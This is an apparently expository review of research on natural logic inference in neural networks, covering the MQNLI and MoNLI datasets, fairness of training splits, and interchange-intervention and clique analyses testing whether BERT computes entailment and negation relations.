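Anyone who happily kicks every rock kicks some large rock. Adding "does not" to the hypothesis changes the relation to alternation, because nobody can happily kick every rock and fail to kick a large rock. Finally, if every tall kid happily kicks every rock, no tall kid fails to kick a large rock, so the label is entailment.

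A composition tree already has the form of a high-level model, with its nodes as the variables. For example, changing the relation between the negated verb phrases from alternation to independence would make the whole pair independent and change the label to neutral. In 2019 the group used the tree to generate training data and to structure two of the networks it tested. The same tree was later used to predict the results of swaps inside BERT.

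### Why a random split was too easy

The 2018 study randomly split its examples into 500,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Three standard kinds of network reached about 96% accuracy on the test examples. Geiger and colleagues found that these networks largely ignored which content words appeared. The networks had learned which quantifiers occurred in which order, whether there was a negation, and which optional slots were empty, so their high accuracy did not show that they had mastered logical reasoning.

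"Every Swiss baker madly rubs some rock" does not entail "Every wild baker sells some rock". A network that detects only whether each slot is filled would treat the second sentence as the first without its adverb, and would therefore label the pair an entailment. On test pairs that are neutral only because of such differences between content words, a network that processes each sentence word by word scored 26.9%.

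In slides for a Stanford class, *Evaluating NLU Models with Harder Generalization Tasks*, Geiger (2019) explains that a network could succeed on the test by memorizing combinations of quantifiers, negation and modifiers, because every combination appeared in training. A pair of sentences has 65,536 possible combinations, far fewer than the number of training examples. A network could give the right label for "every" followed by "not" and "some" without working out how the three interact.

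### Fair training data

The obvious remedy is to withhold some combinations from training, but this can easily make the test impossible. Nobody could work out what an unknown operator does to alternation without seeing it applied to alternation, so a network may fail such a test because its training data lack the necessary examples. Geiger and colleagues argue that two earlier studies had this problem. In 2013, Bowman held out every example in which a particular pair of quantifiers appeared with a particular relation. Sara Veldhoen and Willem Zuidema later held out all the pairs that are equivalent by De Morgan's laws, which were the only examples that showed how certain quantifier pairs treat equivalence and negation.

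Their definition of fairness uses a very simple learner. It receives the shape of the tree and training examples with the correct value at every node. For each node, it stores the output for each combination of inputs it has seen. It evaluates new examples by looking up each node's value, from the leaves to the root. Training data is fair if this learner solves the task perfectly after training on it. This is guaranteed if the data includes every possible combination of inputs to every function in the tree.

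The paper illustrates this with eight sentences of propositional logic. Each consists of a truth value (T or F), the conditional ⇒, and an operator applied to a second truth value. The operator is either ¬, which reverses the value, or ε, which leaves it unchanged. A conditional is false only if its left side is true and its right side is false.

| Training sentence | Right side | Whole | Test sentence | Right side | Whole |
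|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | F | F | T ⇒ ¬T | F | F |
| T ⇒ ¬F | T | T | T ⇒ εT | T | T |
| F ⇒ ¬T | F | T | F ⇒ ¬F | T | T |
| F ⇒ εT | T | T | F ⇒ εF | F | T |

Four training sentences are enough to show ¬ and ε each applied to both T and F, and the conditional with all four combinations of left and right values. The test sentences are still new, because the value after the operator is always the opposite of the value on the left in training and always the same in testing. This difference doesn't affect a learner that passes only the right side's truth value up to the conditional, but a learner that memorized whole sentences would have no basis for answering.

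The same example shows why the learner needs the intermediate values. In training, ¬T appears only in F ⇒ ¬T, which is true whatever the right side is. A learner given only the labels of whole sentences could conclude that ¬ always returns T. That rule fits all four training sentences but gives the wrong answer for T ⇒ ¬T. Labeling ¬T as F in the training data rules out this mistake.

Each MQNLI example has 12 targets: the label of the sentence pair, five relations between phrases such as "happily kicks" and "kicks", and six relations between single words. Pairs of quantifiers or negations need no separate target because each pair has its own signature, so the network can keep the words themselves without losing anything.

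A setting in the data-generating algorithm controls how many ways of reaching an intermediate value appear in training. At one extreme, the training set has only what fairness requires, and at the other, it can draw on every possible example. Geiger and colleagues again sampled 500,000 training examples and drew 10,000 test examples from the pairs that the setting excluded from training.

### Results

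The study compared six networks, starting each with random word vectors of 100 numbers. CBoW averages the word vectors in each sentence, so it ignores word order. The LSTM encoder reads each sentence word by word and keeps a running summary. TreeNN combines vectors according to each sentence's grammar. These three turn the premise and the hypothesis into separate vectors before comparing them. The attention LSTM can compare individual words across the two sentences. CompTreeNN and CompTreeNTN combine both sentences along the composition tree, and CompTreeNTN uses a more powerful function to combine vectors.

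The table shows mean percent accuracy over five runs on the hardest fair task, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows results on the 2018 random split.

| Network | Training | Test | Test, random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBoW | 88.04 ± 0.68 | 53.99 ± 0.27 | 69.66 ± 0.23 |
| TreeNN | 67.01 ± 12.71 | 53.73 ± 8.36 | 95.99 ± 0.11 |
| LSTM encoder | 98.43 ± 0.41 | 52.51 ± 2.78 | 95.61 ± 0.21 |
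| Attention LSTM | 73.66 ± 9.97 | 47.28 ± 0.95 | 95.82 ± 2.16 |
| CompTreeNN | 99.65 ± 0.42 | 80.21 ± 7.71 | 99.85 ± 0.12 |
| CompTreeNTN | 99.92 ± 0.08 | 90.32 ± 2.71 | not in the study |

The four standard networks did better than chance (33%), but on average worse than the 67% that counting negative words achieves. Their best single run, by TreeNN, reached 65.76%. The LSTM encoder got nearly all its training examples right but only about half the test examples, so it had mostly memorized them. Even the networks with the tree built in fell short of the lookup learner's perfect score, and CompTreeNN's results varied a lot with the random starting weights.

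When Geiger and colleagues made the training data more redundant, both of these tree-based networks quickly reached perfect accuracy. The standard networks improved much only when memorization was nearly enough to solve the task. Without the intermediate labels, all six networks failed the hardest task. This failure is expected under the definition of fairness, because labels for whole sentences do not fully determine the intermediate functions.

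The comparison still favors the tree-based networks, because they had to predict the intermediate relations at the matching points in their own computation. The standard networks received each pair of phrases as a separate small problem, so an LSTM could learn that "happily kicks" entails "kicks" without ever computing that relation when it read the full sentences. Fairness guarantees that a learner with the right tree can solve the task, but a network without the tree may fit the same data with some other function.

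Geiger and colleagues concluded that the problem was the models' architecture. Doubling the word vectors to 200 numbers left the results virtually unchanged, so size did not seem to be the cause. CBoW, TreeNN and the LSTM encoder compress each sentence into one vector before the two sentences can interact, whereas natural logic compares them at every level of the tree. The attention LSTM can match words across sentences but cannot repeat the process for progressively larger phrases. Geiger and colleagues allowed that a general-purpose network might someday learn to do this without a built-in tree. In 2021 a fine-tuned BERT reached 88.5% on MQNLI, which contradicted their conclusion about standard models. It did not contradict their narrower point about separate sentence vectors, because BERT reads both sentences together and lets their words interact in every layer.

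## The 2020 test of negation and word meaning in BERT

The words in MQNLI are made up, so a network can master the dataset without knowing that elms are trees. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used real words to test how "not" affects the relation between two nouns, a much smaller piece of natural logic. This was the group's first attempt to find the theory inside a network by swapping internal states. *Modular Representation Underlies Systematic Generalization in Neural Natural Language Inference Models* described the work in July. A workshop published the final version in November as *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. Both versions have the same dataset and main result, but the final version draws a weaker conclusion.

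### Monotonicity NLI

The new dataset, Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), takes its sentences from SNLI, a corpus of about 570,000 sentence pairs that crowd workers wrote in response to photo captions. Geiger and colleagues chose a noun in a random SNLI sentence, looked it up in WordNet, a database that lists broader and narrower terms for each word, and tried each of these terms in its place. They kept a substitution if the new word occurred in SNLI's training data and the new sentence was grammatical and made sense. They did this by hand, removing unnatural sentences and correcting spelling mistakes.

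Each substitution gives two examples, because either sentence can be the premise. For instance, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", while the reverse order is neutral. Without "not", the sentence about flowers entails the one about plants, and the reverse order is neutral.

MoNLI has 2,678 examples: 1,476 are affirmative, and 1,202 have the noun in the scope of "not". The relation between the nouns is forward entailment in exactly half of the examples and reverse entailment in the other half. The labels are split evenly between entailment and neutral. A network therefore can't predict the label from the nouns alone or from the presence of "not" alone.

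The dataset also covers only two of the seven semantic relations, and one noun is always more general than the other. It doesn't test whether a network can recognize that "tree" and "dog" are unrelated. A network could succeed just by identifying which noun is more general.

### The algorithm INFER

Geiger and colleagues wrote the part of natural logic that MoNLI needs as an algorithm called INFER:

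1. Set the variable *lexrel* to the relation between the two nouns.
2. If the sentences contain "not", return the reverse of *lexrel*.
3. Otherwise, return *lexrel*.

Forward entailment corresponds to the label entailment, and reverse entailment corresponds to neutral. The second step is the projectivity signature of "not", restricted to the two relations that occur. It has the form of an exclusive-or, because the label is entailment when either the relation between the nouns is forward entailment or the sentences contain "not", but not both.

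A network could also give the right labels without computing *lexrel* as a separate step. For example, it might learn one set of facts about noun pairs for affirmative sentences and a second, reversed set for sentences with "not". It would then have to learn each noun pair twice, whereas INFER can use the same relation between "elm" and "tree" in any sentence.

### Behavior before and after fine-tuning

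Geiger and colleagues first tested networks that had learned NLI only from SNLI. The July version compares BERT with two older networks, ESIM and Decomposable Attention, both of which can match words across the two sentences. The table shows percent accuracy. Guessing at random between entailment and neutral would score 50% on MoNLI.

| Network | SNLI | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
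| ESIM | 87.9 | 86.6 | 39.4 |
| Decomposable Attention | 85.1 | 84.8 | 16.1 |
| BERT | 90.8 | 94.4 | 2.2 |

BERT's 2.2% accuracy on the negated examples is far too low to be explained by guessing. A network that gave the same answers with and without "not" would be wrong on the negated examples about as often as it was right on the affirmative ones. With BERT's 94.4% on the affirmative examples, such a network would get about 5.6% of the negated ones right. So BERT's answers depended on how the nouns were related and hardly at all on the negation.

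The training data could explain this. Geiger and colleagues found only 38 SNLI examples with "not" or "n't" in both sentences. They then added MNLI, a more varied corpus with about 18,000 such examples, but the results hardly changed. They suggest that MNLI's negated examples seldom require reversing an entailment between words.

Geiger and colleagues next tested whether the networks could learn to use "not" from suitable examples. They split the negated examples so that no substituted noun appeared in both sets, leaving 1,002 examples for training and 200 for testing. A random split would have made the test too easy, because the same nouns would have appeared in both sets and a network could have learned the reversed relation for each noun pair separately. The test is fair by the group's 2019 standard, because the networks had already learned the noun relations from affirmative sentences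 and "not" applies to both relations equally often in the training set.

They fine-tuned each network on varying amounts of this data and kept the version with the best average accuracy on SNLI and the negated test examples. In the final version of the paper, BERT scores 90.0% on negated examples with new nouns and still scores 90.5% on SNLI. The July version gives 94.5% on the negated examples and the same SNLI score. ESIM and Decomposable Attention also learned the negated examples but lost accuracy on SNLI.

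These scores are somewhat optimistic because Geiger and colleagues also used the test sets to choose which version of BERT to keep. The test set is also less varied than its size suggests. They group the noun pairs by a shared word, and the groups for "dog" and "building" make up 152 of the 200 test examples.

Two ablations, each leaving out part of BERT's training, show where its knowledge of nouns came from. With neither general pretraining nor SNLI training, BERT reached only 62.3%. That is still above chance, so the data must contain some regularity that helps a network with no prior knowledge of the words. With pretraining but no SNLI training, it reached 98.5%. Pretraining, in which BERT guesses hidden words in ordinary text, therefore seems to have taught it enough about which nouns are broader than others to do well on the test.

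### Newer models on the same kind of problem

Tan and Blanco (2026) repeated the test on MoNLI's negated examples in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*. Larger versions of BERT and its close relative RoBERTa scored 6.0% after training on SNLI. When Tan and Blanco fine-tuned such models directly on this kind of data, accuracy exceeded 99% on several test sets. They also prompted Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, without examples, and these scored 43.5% and 48.5%. Unlike BERT, the Llama models did not reliably ignore "not", but they did no better than chance.

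Extra training on negation helped only a little. Tan and Blanco trained the models to predict whether the next sentence of a Wikipedia article contains a negation. The best results after this training were 21.5% for RoBERTa and 51.0% for the Llama models.

Slightly larger models can do well on a simpler task. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models an assumption such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and asked whether a claim such as "John visited PlaceA" must be true, must be false or cannot be determined. When both sentences described the same event, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, was almost always right, whichever sentence contained "did not". The task has no broader and narrower nouns, so a model must detect the negation but doesn't need to reverse an entailment between words.

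Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, found more trouble with longer and more natural sentences. They gave Qwen3-4B ten examples and asked it to copy out the part of a sentence that a marked "not", "no" or "n't" applies to. It did this correctly 76.0% of the time, and its accuracy fell considerably when only the answer format changed. All of these models are much weaker than the best systems of 2026, so their scores do not show how those systems would do on MoNLI.

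Yanaka and Yamamoto also argue that benchmarks like MoNLI test only behavior, even though the idea behind them is about how a system represents sentences. In 2020, Geiger and colleagues had likewise called BERT's success weak evidence about how it works internally.

### Thirty-six places to look

If BERT carries out INFER, some part of it should store *lexrel*. Geiger and colleagues considered three tokens (the marker at the front and the two substituted nouns) at each of BERT's 12 layers, which gave 36 vectors per example. They assumed that *lexrel* fills a whole vector and is in the same place for every example.

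They trained probes to read *lexrel* off these vectors, and the results were consistent with INFER. But a probe can read the relation off a vector even if BERT never computes it as a separate step. In MoNLI, the label and whether the sentences contain "not" together determine how the nouns are related, so a sufficiently flexible probe could recover the relation from a vector that held only these two facts.

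Interchange interventions are a stricter test. Any of the 2,678 examples can serve as the base or the source, so testing one location takes 2,678² swaps, or about 7 million. Testing all 36 locations would take more than 250 million. Geiger and colleagues ran a random sample of swaps at each location and chose the one where the successful swaps clustered most, which was the layer-3 vector above the noun in the hypothesis. By layer 3, this vector can also depend on the noun in the premise. They then ran the full set of swaps there.

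### One swap in detail

The swap between "trees/elms" and "pugs/dogs" shows what a single test can establish. In this example, the base has the premise "The man is not drawing trees" and the hypothesis "The man is not drawing elms". The source has the premise "A girl is petting pugs" and the hypothesis "A girl is petting dogs".

INFER predicts that replacing the base's *lexrel* with the source's changes the base's label to neutral. This prediction is informative because each pair is labeled entailment on its own, so the label would stay at entailment if the location held the whole answer or if later layers did not use it.

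However, the same result would occur if the vector held only the noun in the hypothesis. BERT would then compare "trees" with "dogs", and "The man is not drawing trees" does not entail "The man is not drawing dogs". A second source, which swaps the premise and hypothesis about pugs and dogs, distinguishes these two possibilities.

| What the location holds | Output with source "pugs/dogs" | Output with source "dogs/pugs" |
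|---|---|---|
| the relation between the nouns | neutral | entailment |
| the label of the whole pair | entailment | neutral |
| only the noun in the hypothesis | neutral | neutral |
| nothing that later layers use | entailment | entailment |

Only the relation between the nouns produces the pattern in the first row. The test requires the sources to be affirmative. If they also contained "not", their labels would be neutral and entailment, and the first two rows would be identical. Swaps among only negated examples, or among only affirmative ones, therefore cannot distinguish *lexrel* from the final answer. Doan and colleagues warn more generally that a swap with the predicted effect may have moved the source's label, or another correlated feature, instead of the intended variable.

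### Cliques and the greedy search

BERT did not pass all 7 million tests, so Geiger and colleagues looked for subsets of MoNLI on which it passed every test. They treated the examples as points in a graph and connected two examples if swaps between them had the predicted result in both directions. The subsets they wanted are the graph's cliques, which are sets of points in which every pair is connected. If the match were perfect, all of MoNLI would form one clique.

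There is no known efficient way to find the largest clique in a large graph, so Geiger and colleagues used a greedy search, which makes the choice that looks best at each step and never revises it. The search had to avoid cliques in which every example has the same noun relation. Swaps within such a set should never change the output, so they would all succeed even if BERT did not use the location at all. A connection is causal if the swap does change the output.

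The search first repeatedly removes the example with the fewest causal connections, until every remaining example has at least a chosen number of them. It then repeatedly removes the example with the fewest connections of any kind, until only a clique is left. Geiger and colleagues tried thresholds from 1 to 10 for the first step and kept the best results.

They found four separate cliques, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. The largest contains just under 4% of MoNLI, and the four together contain about 9%. BERT can match INFER perfectly within each clique and still fail on swaps between cliques.

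### How surprising the cliques are

Geiger and colleagues compared these sizes with a random graph, in which any two of the 2,678 examples are connected with a probability of 50%. The expected number of cliques of size *k* in such a graph is

C(2678, k) × 2^(−k(k−1)/2)

where *C*(2678, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* examples. The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but its conclusion is correct. For any *k* above 20, the expected number is below 10⁻⁸. The largest clique would usually have 17 or 18 examples, so chance of this kind cannot explain a clique of 98, or even one of 37.

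This baseline describes a location where every swap randomizes the output. Swaps at a location that BERT does not use, by contrast, would never change the output, so any two correctly labeled examples with the same noun relation would be connected. With 1,339 examples of each relation, this could produce two cliques more than ten times the size of the largest in the study.

At least two of the 36 locations, the last layer's vectors above the two nouns, cannot affect the label, because the classifier reads only that layer's vector for the front marker. The clustering that Geiger and colleagues used to choose layer 3 presumably took causal connections into account, since otherwise one of these two vectors would have been the natural choice. Evidence that BERT uses *lexrel* therefore has to come from the causal connections, not from clique size alone.

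The search was designed to guarantee only one causal connection in each clique. When the threshold is above 1, the first stage requires more, but the second stage can remove the extra ones. One causal connection implies others, because it means that both noun relations are present, and every swap between examples with different relations must succeed. A clique of 98 examples has 4,753 pairs. If the two relations are equally common, 2,401 of these pairs, or about half, have different relations. If 97 examples have one relation and one has the other, only 97 pairs do, or 2%.

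The first case would be strong evidence for INFER. The second could occur at a location that usually has no effect, if one unusual example had a label that was easy to change and a vector that changed the labels of the others. In describing the search and its results, Geiger and colleagues do not say how often each of the two relations occurs in any of the cliques. They also do not say how many of the examples contain "not", which we would need to know to rule out that the vectors hold the final label.

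### Shared words within the largest clique

The largest clique is not a representative sample of MoNLI. Geiger and colleagues group the noun pairs by 69 words, and the clique's pairs involve only 13 of them, while a random sample of 98 examples usually involves more than 30. They say it is hard to tell what this clustering reveals about BERT. They call the 69 words hyponyms, or narrower terms, but their list for the negated examples includes "person", "food" and "anything", which look more like the broader terms in their pairs.

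The vector may partly encode which noun is in the hypothesis, as we might expect in an early layer. In affirmative examples whose broader noun is "dogs", the base might be "dogs/pugs" and the source "poodles/dogs". If the swap replaces only the noun in the hypothesis, the base's two sentences become identical, which gives entailment. With base and source exchanged, the swap leaves "poodles" in the premise and "pugs" in the hypothesis, so there is no entailment. INFER predicts both results, even though the vector encodes no relation between the nouns in this scenario.

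This explanation fails for examples with unrelated nouns. Replacing "pugs" in "dogs/pugs" with "trees" from "elms/trees" leaves "dogs" and "trees", which gives neutral, but INFER predicts entailment. If the 13 groups were equal in size, about 93% of the pairs in the clique would be between different groups, so shared words could account for only a small part of the clique. However, the groups may be far from equal.

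### Why the true match may be larger

Geiger and colleagues give several reasons why the cliques may understate how far BERT follows INFER. They tested only one location in full, and another might have given larger cliques. BERT might also store *lexrel* in parts of several vectors, which swapping one whole vector would miss, so the group later searched for *lexrel* in subspaces of a vector. A greedy search may also fail to find the largest clique, even at the right location.

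Cliques are also a very strict measure, since one failed swap is enough to keep two examples out of the same clique. If 90% of all pairs in MoNLI were connected and the missing connections were scattered at random, the largest clique would have only about 85 examples. Even with 99% connected, it would have about 500, less than a fifth of the dataset. A clique of 98 is compatible with a high average success rate, and also with a location that works only for a small, unusual group of examples. Geiger and colleagues did not report the average success rates for pairs with the same relation and for pairs with different relations, which would have helped to distinguish these cases.

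### How the claim changed between July and November

The July version was about modularity, the idea that a mind or network has reusable parts that it can combine in new ways. It drew on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who with Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that human abilities come in related groups. For instance, anyone who understands "the puppy loves Sandy" can also understand "Sandy loves the puppy". Geiger and colleagues argued that networks that generalize in this systematic way do so through modular representations. They called the cliques "conclusive evidence" that BERT forms such representations for several large sets of examples.

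The clique sizes are the same in the November version, but Geiger and colleagues conclude only that BERT "at least partially embeds a theory of lexical entailment and negation", and they say that BERT matches the algorithm only on subsets of MoNLI. Supporting the claim in the July title, that modular representation *underlies* generalization, would have required comparing networks that generalize with networks that do not, and they had run swaps on only one fine-tuned BERT.

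They also changed what counts as a successful swap. In July, they compared BERT's prediction after a swap with its prediction when both nouns from the source replaced those in the base. For the base about trees and elms, the second prediction was whether "The man is not drawing pugs" entails "The man is not drawing dogs". A network that ignored "not" would wrongly predict entailment. If its vector encoded the noun relation, it would also predict entailment after the swap, so the swap would count as successful.

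By the July standard, even the original BERT, which got 2.2% of the negated examples right, could have appeared perfectly modular. In the final version, the prediction comes from INFER and is neutral in this case, so a network that ignores "not" fails. The two standards differ only when BERT mislabels the new pair, and those errors matter most for judging whether BERT has learned what "not" does.

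## The 2021 test of a full natural logic model in BERT

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MQNLI, the artificial dataset with two quantifiers per sentence, and looked inside the model for a much larger part of natural logic than the 2020 study had examined. INFER, the algorithm from that earlier study, has one intermediate variable with two possible values, while the composition tree for MQNLI has 14 intermediate variables, which involve all seven semantic relations.

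### Training BERT on MQNLI

Geiger and colleagues used the hardest of the fair training sets from 2019, which had 500,000 sentence pairs. To each pair they added 11 short examples made from its parts, such as "happy baker" and "baker", each labeled with its semantic relation. As a result, 11 of every 12 training examples were words and phrases rather than sentences. BERT received these phrases in their usual positions, with the rest of the sentence hidden.

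They filled every empty slot with a padding token so that each slot had the same position in every example. Swaps could then use a location such as the vector above the premise's object adjective even when the object had no adjective. They also split "not every" and "does not" into separate words so that BERT could use what it had learned about each word in pretraining.

BERT reached 88.50% on the test set. A bidirectional LSTM trained from scratch reached 46.32%, despite getting 99.42% of its training examples right, and BERT without pretraining scored about 49.1%. Both did worse than the 67% that a network could get just by counting negative words.

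BERT has no built-in tree, yet it did better than CompTreeNN, a tree-shaped network that scored 80.21% and that Geiger and colleagues treat as an idealized upper bound. BERT came close to the best tree-shaped network, CompTreeNTN, but did not beat it. Geiger and colleagues had reported 90.32% for CompTreeNTN in 2019 but left it out of their comparison with BERT. The 2019 scores are averages over five runs, while BERT's score is from the run that did best on a separate set of examples.

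One possible explanation is that BERT had built something like the tree in its own layers.

### Fourteen variables, one at a time

Nine of the 14 variables compare the two words in a slot, such as the two object nouns. Three more combine these comparisons to relate the subject noun phrases, the object noun phrases, and the verbs with their adverbs. Another adds the object and its quantifier to relate phrases like "happily kicks every rock" and "kicks some large rock". The last adds negation. The root of the tree then combines the result with the subject to give the relation between the whole sentences.

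The object noun phrase matters most for the results. If the nouns differ, the two phrases are independent. If the nouns match, the relation depends on the adjectives. It is equivalence if the adjectives match or are both missing, forward entailment if only the premise has one, reverse entailment if only the hypothesis has one, and independence if they differ.

Testing the whole tree at once would require guessing where BERT stores all 14 variables. Geiger and colleagues considered at least 44 locations for each variable, which gives more than 10²³ possible combinations. Even with the right combination, a full test would give each variable a value from its own source example, and with 1,000 examples there are 10⁴⁵ ways to pick a base and 14 sources.

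Geiger and colleagues call a search through every possible location intractable, so they made a smaller high-level model for each variable. The model for the object noun phrase, for instance, computes the relation between the two phrases from their four words, then the final answer from that relation and the other 14 words. It doesn't specify how BERT handles the rest of the sentence. Because each model has only one intermediate variable, swaps between pairs of examples are enough to test it completely.

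This approach cannot show that the variables feed into one another as the tree requires. BERT might use the relation between object noun phrases without computing the relation between the verb phrases that contain them. Two variables might also pass their tests on different sets of sentences. In *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*, Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023) later developed swaps that can test several variables together by taking values from several sources at once.

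### The baker example

Geiger and colleagues illustrate a swap with a base that pairs "some happy baker" with "no baker". Its label is contradiction because if some happy baker sings, for example, it is false that no baker sings. The source pairs "every happy person" with "some happy baker", and its label is entailment.

In the base, the relation between the noun phrases is forward entailment, since every happy baker is a baker. In the source, it is reverse entailment, since happy people include happy bakers. The swap should therefore change the base's relation from forward to reverse entailment. The table shows how "some" in the premise and "no" in the hypothesis affect each relation.

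| Relation between noun phrases | Premise | Hypothesis | Relation between sentences | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equivalence | Some baker sings | No baker sings | negation | contradiction |
| forward entailment | Some happy baker sings | No baker sings | alternation | contradiction |
| reverse entailment | Some baker sings | No happy baker sings | cover | neutral |
| independence | Some baker sings | No kid sings | independence | neutral |

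With reverse entailment, both sentences can be true, because the only bakers who sing may be unhappy ones. The predicted label is therefore neutral.

Geiger and colleagues give the same label, but their explanation contains a slip that does not affect the prediction. They write that the swap changes the relation in the base to entailment, but it was already entailment. They then describe the result as "some happy person" and "no baker". That pair is also neutral, but only because the two noun phrases are independent.

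The example also uses "person" and "baker" as related words, although different nouns in MQNLI are always independent. A source from the actual dataset could pair "every baker" with "some happy baker", which again gives reverse entailment between the noun phrases and the label entailment. Swapping from this source can separate several hypotheses about a location:

| What the location holds | Output after the swap |
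|---|---|
| the relation between the noun phrases | neutral |
| the label of the whole pair | entailment |
| only the premise's noun phrase | contradiction |
| only the hypothesis's noun phrase | contradiction |
| nothing that later layers use | contradiction |

But the output would also be neutral if the location held both noun phrases word for word and later layers compared them. Swaps at this location cannot rule out that possibility, because moving both phrases also moves their relation. A successful test shows that information about the relation passes through the location, but BERT may not have computed the relation by that point.

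### The experiments

For each network, Geiger and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples that it labeled correctly. Any example can be the base or the source, which gives 1 million ordered pairs. They ran every pair at every location they considered. For most variables, the locations were the vectors above the words being compared and above the special markers that separate the sentences. They tested 11 of BERT's 12 layers, leaving out the last because only its vector above the front marker affects the label. The 14 variables and 11 layers make 154 experiments, which took an average of 1.15 hours each, or about a week in total.

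As in 2020, they measured success by the size of the largest clique and excluded cliques in which no swap was supposed to change anything. They call an ordered pair of examples impactful if putting the source's value into the high-level model changes its output on the base. For a base *e*, a source *e′* and a high-level model *C* with intermediate variable *V*, the condition is

C[V ← V(e′)](e) ≠ C(e)

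The baker example is impactful because the label changes from contradiction to neutral. Geiger and colleagues counted a clique only if it contained at least one impactful pair.

The table shows the largest clique for each variable as a percentage of the 1,000 examples. The last column shows whether the short training examples included labels for that variable.

| Variable | LSTM | BERT | Labeled in training |
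|---|---|---|---|
| object noun phrase | 0.7 | 38.3 | yes |
| negation | 0.7 | 21.4 | no |
| object adjective | 0.9 | 14.1 | yes |
| subject quantifier | 0.7 | 13.1 | no |
| verb phrase with negation | 0.9 | 11.8 | yes |
| verb with adverb | 0.4 | 11.4 | yes |
| verb | 0.4 | 11.4 | yes |
| object noun | 0.7 | 8.8 | yes |
| adverb | 1.4 | 7.9 | yes |
| object quantifier | 0.9 | 7.3 | no |
| subject adjective | 2.5 | 6.7 | yes |
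| subject noun phrase | 1.0 | 6.7 | yes |
| subject noun | 1.2 | 5.5 | yes |

The main results omit the fourteenth variable, the relation between the verb phrases with their objects but without negation.

The best location for the object noun phrase was the fourth-layer vector above the premise's object adjective. There, BERT matched the high-level model on every swap among 383 examples. Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT partially realizes the natural logic model, while the LSTM shows no such structure.

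The LSTM is a useful check that the method does not find large cliques in every network. But it has a different architecture from BERT, was not pretrained and is much less accurate, so the comparison cannot show that natural logic is the reason for BERT's success.

The 38.3% is also much higher than the result in the 2020 study, where the largest clique covered just under 4% of MoNLI. Part of this difference comes from the smaller sample in the 2021 test. If 90% of pairs were connected at random, the largest clique would have about 70 of 1,000 examples (7%), but only about 85 of MoNLI's 2,678 (3%).

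### What a large clique can contain

Geiger and colleagues argue that one impactful pair in a clique "guarantees the high-level variable is being used". This is true for that pair, but it is little evidence about the other examples. In MoNLI, changing the relation between the nouns always changes the label, so one impactful pair implies many others. In MQNLI, changing a relation often leaves the label the same. For example, if the subject nouns differ, the sentences are neutral whatever the relation between the object noun phrases.

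We can estimate how often this happens. Before the 2019 study balanced the labels, 98% of its sentence pairs were neutral, even though the four relations between object noun phrases were equally common. If this relation is independent of the rest of the sentence pair, at most 8% of pairs could get a label other than neutral under at least one of the four relations. So at least 94% of neutral pairs stay neutral whichever relation a swap gives them.

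About a third of MQNLI examples are neutral. So even at a location that BERT does not use, about 300 of the 1,000 examples would pass every test with one another, because BERT would keep giving the same correct answer. The rule about impactful pairs excludes a set made up only of these examples. But adding one example with another label could make the set count, provided that this example passed its tests with all the others.

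Such examples cannot be easy to find, because otherwise the LSTM and most of the other variables in BERT would also have produced large cliques. But a clique's size doesn't show how many of its swaps were supposed to change the label. The success rate on impactful pairs alone is a better measure, and Geiger and colleagues also mapped it across BERT's layers. Only a few locations stood out on these maps for the object noun phrase. However, the comparison between high-level models relies on clique sizes.

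### Rival models

If BERT groups the object's adjectives and nouns together, a high-level model that groups different words should fit it less well. Geiger and colleagues tested 22 alternatives to the object noun phrase model. Ten leave out one or two of its four words, and twelve add a word from elsewhere in the sentences. None produced a clique larger than 38.3%, which they take as further support for the natural logic model.

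| Change to the group of four words | Largest clique (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 38.3 |
| add the premise's subject noun | 37.2 |
| add the premise's verb | 35.6 |
| add the hypothesis's negation | 34.4 |
| leave out the premise's noun | 33.8 |
| leave out the hypothesis's noun | 31.9 |
| leave out the hypothesis's adjective | 15.7 |
| leave out both nouns | 14.1 |
| leave out both adjectives | 8.8 |

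The closest alternative model adds the premise's subject noun and reaches 37.2%, a difference of 11 examples in 1,000. That difference is too small to show that the natural logic model fits better. A simple proportion near 38% typically varies by about 1.5 percentage points between samples of this size. Clique sizes may vary more or less than that, but the study has only one sample and one fine-tuned BERT for this comparison.

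The rival violates the theory's compositional structure, in which the relation between "happy baker" and "baker" as objects does not depend on the subject.

However, the near tie has another possible explanation. The rival predicts that a swap brings the source's subject noun into the base's premise. With 100 possible nouns, the new noun will almost never match the hypothesis's subject noun, so the predicted label is almost always neutral. The rival would therefore fit any location where a swap disrupts BERT's computation enough that it outputs "neutral", and it would fit most neutral examples regardless of what the location holds.

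The rivals that leave out words show the same pattern. Six of them separate the two object nouns, so a swap moves one noun without the other. These six also predict neutral for nearly every swap, and their cliques range from 31.6% to 33.8%, close to the share of neutral examples in the dataset. The other four move both nouns or neither, and their cliques are only 8.8% to 15.8%. This suggests that the rivals' larger cliques consist mostly of neutral examples.

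The object noun phrase model makes more varied predictions. When the relation between object noun phrases is the same in the base and the source, it predicts that the label stays the same, while the closest rival usually predicts neutral. Separate success rates for impactful pairs and the remaining pairs would show which model is right more often, but the clique sizes combine the two.

The comparisons with nouns alone (8.8%) and adjectives alone (14.1%) are more informative, because those alternatives do not predict neutral for nearly every swap. They suggest that BERT uses the object's adjectives and nouns together, but do not establish that it ignores everything else.

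The published results for the rivals may also contain a copying error. The values 16.2, 13.4 and 12.0 appear twice in the same order, for different added words, and one row label is repeated. The reported result for adding the hypothesis's subject noun is 12.0%, far below the 37.2% for adding the premise's, even though both rivals should predict neutral about equally often. BERT might treat the two sentences differently, but the repeated numbers make this hard to judge.

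### Where probes found the relations

Geiger and colleagues also trained probes to predict the relations from BERT's vectors, using 12,800 examples that BERT had labeled correctly. They measured each probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy minus that of a control probe trained on arbitrary labels.

The probes found the relation between the object noun phrases at nearly every location, while swaps worked at only a few. The control did not change this result.

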